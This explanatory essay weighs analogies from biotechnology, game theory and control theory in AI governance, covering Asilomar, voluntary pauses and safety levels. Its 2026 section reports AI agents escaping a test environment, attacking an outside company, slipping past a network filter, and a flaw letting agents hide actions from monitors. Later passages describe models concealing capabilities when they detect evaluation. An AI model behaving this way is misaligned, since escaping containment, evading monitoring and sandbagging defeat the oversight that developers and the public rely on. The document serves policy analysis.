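# Analogies from biotechnology, game theory and control theory in AI governance

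## What does an analogy contribute to an argument about AI governance, and how can it be tested?

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that guide how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The field is young and has few precedents of its own, so people arguing about it often borrow from older fields. Biotechnology has a long record of handling dangerous research and products through voluntary halts, graded laboratory precautions (biosafety levels), and regulators who decide whether a company may sell a new drug. Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each participant's best choice depends on the others' choices, and writers apply it to competition between AI companies or between states. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics for keeping a changing system near a desired state, as a thermostat keeps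 a room near a set temperature.

Some terms from these fields need defining first. A player is any person, company or state whose choice affects the outcome of a game. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one player. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and also for both to keep right, so the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen. Feedback is the use of a system's measured output to change its later behaviour. Containment is the set of physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a hazard inside a laboratory or test environment.

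### How an analogical argument works

*Analogy*, by the psychologist Gentner (2025), defines analogy as a similarity of relations, meaning that the same system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things look alike. For example, the relation between a drug company and its patients may resemble the relation between an AI company and its users, even though a pill does not resemble a file of numbers. The familiar side is called the source and the unfamiliar side the target. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses the term "candidate inference" for a fact that someone posits about the target to complete the structure it shares with the source. Someone still has to check whether the inference is true of the target.

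In a common argument about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, drug regulation is the source of the analogy and the release of a frontier model is the target. The shared feature is that buyers cannot judge the product's hazards for themselves. Proponents conclude that a regulator should demand test evidence before release, because trials before sale catch many dangerous drugs. This conclusion depends on whether tests can also catch dangerous AI models. They may well reveal much less than drug trials do, in which case the conclusion fails even if buyers of AI are as ignorant as patients.

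An analogy that fails in this way may already have been useful as a source of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to generate ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it notes that the two roles are hard to separate completely. For example, someone who gets the idea of pre-release testing from drug law can defend it on other grounds.

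People use the word "analogy" for three different things. The first is a historical case, such as a moratorium that scientists placed on their own research. It happened once, and nobody can rerun it without the moratorium to see what difference it made. The second is an institution to copy, such as a drug regulator. An institution has a longer record because it has made many decisions, but it relies on courts, laboratories and trained inspectors that a copy might lack. The third is a formal model, such as a game or a feedback loop. A model is a deduction, so it supplies no evidence about the world by itself and supports its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by defecting although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, describes AI developers only if their payoffs have that order.

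### Do comparisons change what people decide?

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI survey by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons and sorts them into five themes. The themes are what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an optimisation process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk).

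Maas argues that analogies shape policy at five stages, beginning with innovation. By one account he cites, describing electric cars as computers on wheels helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Analogies then affect which academics study a technology and with what methods, and after that which harms reach the political agenda. Campaigners gained support for bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by emphasising the injuries these weapons inflict, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". At the fourth stage, analogies influence which tools officials choose when they write rules. Those who think of AI as a product tend to use product safety law, which does little about risks that arise during development. The fifth stage is in the courts, where plaintiffs in copyright suits over image generators called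 the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, and on that description training may be lawful.

These are illustrations, and a metaphor that appears alongside a policy did not necessarily cause it. For evidence of cause, the Institute for Law & AI survey cites an experiment from another domain. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime statistics in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement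 (more police, longer sentences) and social reform (schools, jobs, root causes). Enforcement was the more common answer in both groups, at 74% in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. Most students said the statistics had influenced their answer, and only 15 (3%) named the metaphor.

In another experiment the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was nearly as large, at 71% against 54%. It almost disappeared (64% against 65%) when participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. So the gap seems to have come from the comparison rather than from exposure to the word alone.

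Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find the effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people after exclusions. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person's top two from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average scores were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version, with no significant difference. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime shifted people towards enforcement whatever the wording.

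Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale of 100, its rating had fallen from 59, slightly on the enforcement side, to 37, on the reform side, by 2014. Recoding that item restored a gap of about five percentage points in the largest of the disputed experiments, but a result that depends on how one answer is coded is fragile. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it dropped the ambiguous item and offered only street patrols or education reform. Among its 521 participants, 61.0% of those who read "beast" chose patrols, against 53.4% of those who read "virus". In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the effect as larger than the gap in opinion between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment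 the party gap was 22 points and the metaphor gap was under 8.

The wider literature is consistent with a modest effect. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled experiments with 34,783 participants and found that metaphorical frames shift political beliefs and attitudes, more so when the metaphor structures the reasoning of a whole message than when it appears only in single words. The effects are small and vary considerably. Results for framing in general are also inconsistent. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on welfare policy, found clear effects in about 30% of studies, none in 9% and mostly mixed results in the rest. A minister who hears that AI is like the atom bomb will probably be swayed slightly by the comparison, perhaps without noticing, but this is a guess based on studies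 of students and online volunteers, who had no officials advising them and nothing at stake.

### What survives when the two domains differ

Scholars have examined the comparison with the atom bomb more systematically than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than the critics think, because much of what writers take from nuclear history does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology.

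She finds three such uses. First, writers can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to state precisely how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. Second, the nuclear analogy provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance, and one of the reviewed works concludes that rivals will not see AI proposals as fair if they lock in one country's lead. Third, the analogy widens the range of options people will discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious statesmen and scientists considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so a comparable proposal for AI computing hardware has at least a precedent.

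Hatz's claim holds for concepts and for bolder options, since neither involves a prediction that AI will follow the same course as nuclear technology. The claim is harder to support for warnings. A warning that a nuclear success would not be repeated with AI requires only a relevant difference between the two cases, but a warning that a nuclear failure would be repeated requires a closer similarity, because the cause of the failure must be present again. Hatz also included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her sample was likely to contain uses for the analogy and cannot show how often it has misled anyone.

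### A four-step test

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for a loose comparison taken whole. An argument for a policy, however, usually needs one particular feature of the source field to hold for AI as well, and that is a claim about the world which may be false. Four steps bring it into the open:

1. Name the transferred property, meaning the specific feature of the source that the argument needs AI to share. "AI is like nuclear technology" names none.
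2. Find what produced that property in the source field. For a formal model, this means finding the assumptions that yield the conclusion.
3. Ask whether the same cause exists for AI.
4. If it does not, say what follows. The conclusion may collapse, it may survive in a narrower form, or some other mechanism may do the same job.

The comparison between computer chips and uranium is a good test case. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would govern AI by controlling advanced chips, much as non-proliferation policy controls the material for nuclear bombs. The property carried over from uranium to chips is that whoever controls a scarce physical input controls who can build the dangerous technology.

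The nuclear case has this property because every bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, which is hard to make and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect.

Only part of this analogy carries over to AI. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. The analogy is weaker still after training, which produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training required, so there is no second scarce supply to withhold.

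The narrower conclusion is that chip controls can plausibly limit who trains a frontier model, but do much less to limit who uses one after its weights have leaked or its developer has published them. A policy that relies on chip controls therefore also needs to secure the weights. The advocates of chip controls whose work Hatz describes concede most of this, and borrow the logic of input control without claiming that chips behave like uranium.

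### Features of AI that strain comparisons

When the test fails for AI, it tends to fail at the question about causes, and for a handful of recurring reasons.

- Copying costs almost nothing. A reactor stays where its builders put it, whereas leaked weights can reach thousands of machines, and no recall will retrieve them. Pathogens also multiply, so biology fits better here than nuclear engineering does.
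- A frontier model is general-purpose. A drug regulator reviews a product for stated uses in stated patients. The same AI model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and nobody can list its uses in advance. This is also the main reason why scholars, on Hatz's reading, decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race.
- Developers discover some capabilities only after training. An engineer designs a bridge for a known load. An AI developer trains a model, tests it to see what it can do, and may learn more from its users later. Rules that assign precautions by level of hazard therefore have to work from a guess while training is under way.
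- The technology changes fast. Evidence about one model may say little about its successor, and Hatz suggests that the most relevant nuclear precedent might shift faster than researchers can study it.
- Behaviour may respond to oversight. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, might behave better during the test than afterwards. Bacteria do not improve their conduct for an inspection, and a room does not cool down to satisfy the thermostat. Companies and people do adjust to being watched, so for this feature financial auditing may be a closer source than the laboratory.

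## Have biologists' voluntary halts worked, and would they work for AI?

People who propose a pause in AI development often cite a moratorium that biologists observed in 1974 and 1975. It covered some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms.

### From the Berg letter to the NIH guidelines

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins in 1972. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. The following year Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any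 two organisms. Scientists who heard him speak voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which formed a committee under Berg.

The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strains did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for careful consideration of a broader class of work, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee conceded that its concern rested on "potential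 rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the whole field observed it. Nobody enforced it, so this means only that no breach is known.

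The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. The organisers doubted that they would reach any agreement. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists and their institutions might face in court if a recombinant organism hurt someone. The talk frightened his listeners, and Grace counts it among the reasons they produced recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against them.

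The conference recommended that research resume under four levels of precaution, matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and that scientists continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. The precautions combined physical containment, such as laboratory barriers, with biological containment, the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but followed them anyway, and according to Grace they did so more rigorously than most universities. As evidence accumulated that the organisms were fairly safe, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

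### Why scientists complied

Grace collects explanations from participants and observers, and some fit the facts better than others.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that voluntary agreement was easier because the field was small. The field's leaders also made the request themselves. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique, signed it even though they could lose experiments of their own.

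Public funding is a good explanation for why scientists followed the guidelines, because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants. It is a weaker explanation for why they observed the moratorium, which no funder enforced.

Few companies had a stake in the technology in 1974. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products later weakened support for proposals in Congress to ban the research, so a request for a halt might have met more resistance a few years later. But the companies that followed the NIH guidelines had strong incentives to be careful and more money than universities to spend on safety. Commercial interest therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to stopping work than to doing it more safely.

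The halt also required little sacrifice. It lasted about seven months and did not affect most of molecular biology, and the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. Finally, many scientists feared that legislators would restrict their work if they did not restrict it themselves.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Berg remembers Asilomar as a success. He thinks that scientists earned more public trust by warning of dangers in their own work than they would have if somebody else had done so, and that they kept control of rules that could loosen as knowledge improved. Grace is more reserved. She agrees that informal pressure worked remarkably well and that laboratory safety improved, but the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the precautions were never really tested.

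Grace illustrates how much might have depended on the type of hazard. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and strict precautions halve the rate. If each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half of the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay the expected destruction from one month away to two. She also doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field on ambiguous evidence. Pollack, who had raised the first objection, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if the work had been his own.

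Critics object to who made the decisions at Asilomar. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on the work of Ben Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science and society. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and kept to laboratory hazards that experts could manage. Hurlbut argues that this model "gets democracy wrong" because the people who stand to gain from a technology decide which of its risks count, and the public learns of their decision afterwards.

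Much of this is compatible with the favourable reading. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore say the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, which is what the critics object to. A narrow agenda can help experts agree while shutting everyone else out. The readings conflict over whether the process earned trust. Berg thinks it did, whereas an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the fiftieth anniversary argues that self-regulation won short-term acquiescence but eventually bred distrust. The evidence from the 1970s is mixed. Congress never regulated the research, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

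Some of the original organisers later accepted part of the criticism. At a follow-up workshop 25 years after Asilomar, which many of them attended, participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had polarised, and scientists now had commercial conflicts of interest that undermined their claim to govern themselves.

### Three later cases in biology

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments can make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals for this work. It lasted far longer than the 1974 halt, but the government enforced it through control of grants and could only ask researchers with other funding to comply.

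Gene editing shows what happens when one person ignores the request. In 2015 Berg helped organise a meeting on editing human embryos, this time with ethicists and lawyers, and the participants strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the twins were born. A norm that nearly everyone follows can limit harm that grows with the number of violators, but it isn't enough when one violation does the damage.

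In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life. Nobody could yet make such an organism, so researchers had to give up very little to comply, and it is too early to know whether they will still comply once they can make one.

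### From the Asilomar AI Principles to the halts of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, named its January 2017 AI conference after Asilomar and held it there. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term issues. Blue and Hogan criticise them as vague and as another case of insiders setting the terms of debate. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had just released. No leading developer stopped. The biologists had halted their work before meeting to write rules, whereas the AI letter came six years after the principles, when companies were already selling the technology. The field also had no agreed way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

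Companies halted some work in 2026, each by its own decision. OpenAI stopped first, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had taken a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also cited as a reason early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later reported restarting it on 28 August.

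OpenAI's next halt was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

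OpenAI also decided, on 28 September, to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay to the product line was modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

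Anthropic's first halt also followed incidents, in which its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

Anthropic's second halt was precautionary. On 30 November, its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves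 as its developers intend. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research runs are continuing, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In early December 2026, the delay was still in force, and neither company had announced a general halt.

### Which causes of compliance carry over?

Advocates of a voluntary AI pause draw on biology for the idea that a whole field will stop dangerous work because respected colleagues ask it to. The AI halts of 2026 are not yet evidence of this, because each company stopped only its own work, usually after something had gone wrong. Only Anthropic's November delay came before any demonstrated harm, as the biologists' 1974 halt did, and it did not require any other company to join.

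Some of the causes of the 1974 moratorium do exist in AI. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so fewer parties would have to agree than in molecular biology. In 2015, Grace found that AI largely lacked leadership from inside the field, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now argue for slowing down. Fear of outside control is present too, although Amodei is asking for legislation rather than trying to avoid it.

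It is less clear whether a halt in AI can be as narrow as the one in 1974. Biologists could tell from an experiment's plan whether the Berg letter covered it. Some AI capabilities are discovered only after training, so developers need another way to decide what a halt covers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But companies test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. No company has yet agreed to a ceiling.

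The largest gap is that frontier AI research has no main funder that can attach safety conditions to its money, as the NIH could. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who may oppose such conditions. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, pointed out that OpenAI's August pause came as some shareholders complained that its revenue was growing too slowly. Amodei has recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, while Amodei presents the shorter period as an experiment that the company may extend.

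Investors do not always react badly to caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it disclosed the pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though one day's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay. Competition may constrain companies more than investors do. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, a company could probably pause alone for six weeks and stay ahead, but it could lose its lead during a halt as long as the seven-month one in 1974.

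Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an AI company has stopped. A biologist who broke the moratorium could hardly have published the result, and an unpublished experiment would have done little for their career. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without revealing how or when it trained it. Liu reported suspicions that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages anyway. Neither suspicion comes with evidence, but the public cannot rule either out.

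Independent evaluators inside the companies could help. Anthropic has begun to admit them, and OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, review its internal safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

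The biological record supports a narrower proposal than a general voluntary pause. A handful of AI companies could plausibly keep to a short halt on a precisely defined kind of training if outsiders can check it. A longer halt would need a substitute for the NIH's control over grants, such as a licence that a company loses if it continues training. As the gene-editing case illustrates, even near-universal compliance would fail if one developer could cause a catastrophe alone. Amodei takes a similar view of voluntary measures and says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

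## Can biosafety levels for laboratories be copied for AI models?

Unlike a moratorium, biosafety levels let research continue under precautions that increase with the hazard. The NIH's 1976 guidelines graded precautions for recombinant DNA research. In 1984, the NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a manual that applied four levels to work with infectious organisms in general. Several AI developers now use their own levels, and a November 2026 proposal would have the US government set them.

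### What a biosafety level describes

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (sixth edition, 2020) defines each biosafety level as a set of practices, safety equipment and building features. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below.

| Biosafety level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms not known to make healthy adults ill | Open benches, hand-washing, basic laboratory discipline |
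| 2 | Organisms that cause human disease of moderate severity | Restricted access, staff trained for the organism, safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or fine droplets |
| 3 | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Organisms with a high risk of life-threatening disease, often without a vaccine or treatment | An isolated zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, showers on leaving |

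A scale of "risk groups", separate from the biosafety levels, ranks organisms. The CDC and NIH warn laboratories against choosing a level from the risk group alone, because the danger also depends on what people do with the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the CDC advised laboratories to run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but to grow the virus at level 3.

A laboratory chooses its level through a risk assessment. Staff first identify the organism's hazards, including how easily it infects people, how it spreads and how severe the disease is. They then look at the procedure, since a machine that sprays fine droplets into the air is riskier than a sealed tube. They choose a level and any extra precautions, review the choice with biosafety specialists, check that everyone can do the work safely, and revisit the assessment as conditions change. When information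 about an organism is scarce, the manual recommends safeguards that may turn out to be stronger than necessary. The manual is advisory, but many funders and regulators require laboratories to follow it.

### How Anthropic turned the idea into AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it would handle more capable models. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as a model that could give instructions for a biological weapon, but only instructions that were too unreliable to help much or that a search engine could also find. Anthropic placed its own models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially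 raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training ASL-3 models.

The description of ASL-3 served as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. Anthropic would test whether a model was approaching this threshold each time "effective compute" grew fourfold during training. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would also test every three months, in case better tools or techniques had made an existing model more capable. Because a model could become dangerous between tests, the company designed them to give early warning, and aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute.

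Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 24 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests should give warning from 4 units. If a test at 3.9 units finds nothing, the next test, at four times the compute, takes place at 15.6 units and gives the warning before the model reaches 24. But if the tests underestimate the model and give warning only from 8 units, a clean result at 7.9 lets training continue to 31.6, past the danger point, before anyone tests again. The warning point can be too high by a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) before a model can cross the danger threshold between tests. This leaves little room for error while testers are still learning how to draw out what a model can do.

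A warning would trigger the required safeguards, the third part of the scheme. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at considerable expense. It could not release the model if expert testers, trying hard to misuse it, found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

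The 2023 policy sorted the models themselves into levels, whereas the CDC's biosafety manual assigns levels to safeguards, not organisms. A revision in October 2024 brought the policy closer to the manual by separating capability thresholds, which describe models, from ASL standards, which describe safeguards.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the standard because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The biosafety manual recommends a similar approach for poorly understood organisms.

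Other companies adopted the same structure. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR found that the policies share capability thresholds, security measures for model weights and restrictions on how people can use a released model, but each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is based on "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to get earlier warning.

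Anthropic has moved away from a fixed scale of safety levels. Version 3 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. It also drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The policy still has thresholds, but each applies to a specific type of danger. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage.

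The second threshold is already difficult to apply. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a capable team considerably without helping it to invent a new weapon. But Anthropic has to use its judgement to tell these kinds of help apart, because nobody can safely test the work in full. Biologists also use judgement when they choose a biosafety level, but for most organisms they can consult records of who fell ill and how.

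### The November 2026 proposal for government hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that companies should no longer define the levels. It is an unsigned policy outline with no bill number or legal text. It argues that nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI has no agreed way to identify dangerous models and no agreed safeguards for each degree of danger.

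Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, would write a common scale with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for carrying them out. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards fitted the level. The proposal would also hold military AI to standards like those for other weapons systems. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

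The scale is modeled on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, both of which start from an identifiable material. An engineer can categorize a nuclear facility largely by adding up the radioactive material it will hold and comparing the total with a published limit. AI has no such inventory, so the agencies would first have to agree on tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier plan for federal regulation, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, or loss of control. It warns of a sequencing problem, in which a government enacts the quick parts of a regime before the slow technical parts exist.

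Six months therefore looks optimistic. More than 200 experts contributed to the biosafety manual, and they were revising a scheme that laboratories had used for decades. NIST's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). In November the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The proposal would bring in larger agencies, which might make up for this, but somebody would still have to settle disagreements among them.

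The levels would also need a legal basis. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and may find some Republican support for AI legislation, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

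### Choosing precautions before the hazard is known

AI policymakers hope to copy the biosafety practice of putting the right precautions in place before dangerous work starts. Biologists can usually do this because they know the organism. A laboratory that orders a tuberculosis culture can look up how the disease spreads and prepare the room before the culture arrives. AI developers, however, discover some capabilities only after training, when someone may already be able to steal or misuse the model's weights.

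Biologists, like AI developers, sometimes have to choose precautions before they know how dangerous their work is. They may handle unknown viruses, and gain-of-function experiments can produce organisms with properties that nobody has observed before. In these cases, they make a provisional judgement from related organisms and err on the side of caution. AI developers could do the same, judging from a model's predecessors and the scale of the planned training. Amodei's outline for legislation would require such assessments before companies train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*.

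Such an assessment is a forecast, and a poor one may be worse than none if it is used to justify weak safeguards. A prudent developer would start each new frontier model under the safeguards for the most dangerous abilities it might plausibly acquire, then relax them after testing. This is expensive, and most of the burden falls on the leading companies, whose earlier models are the least useful for predicting what new ones can do. The later testing may also be unreliable, because a model that detects it is being evaluated may conceal what it can do.

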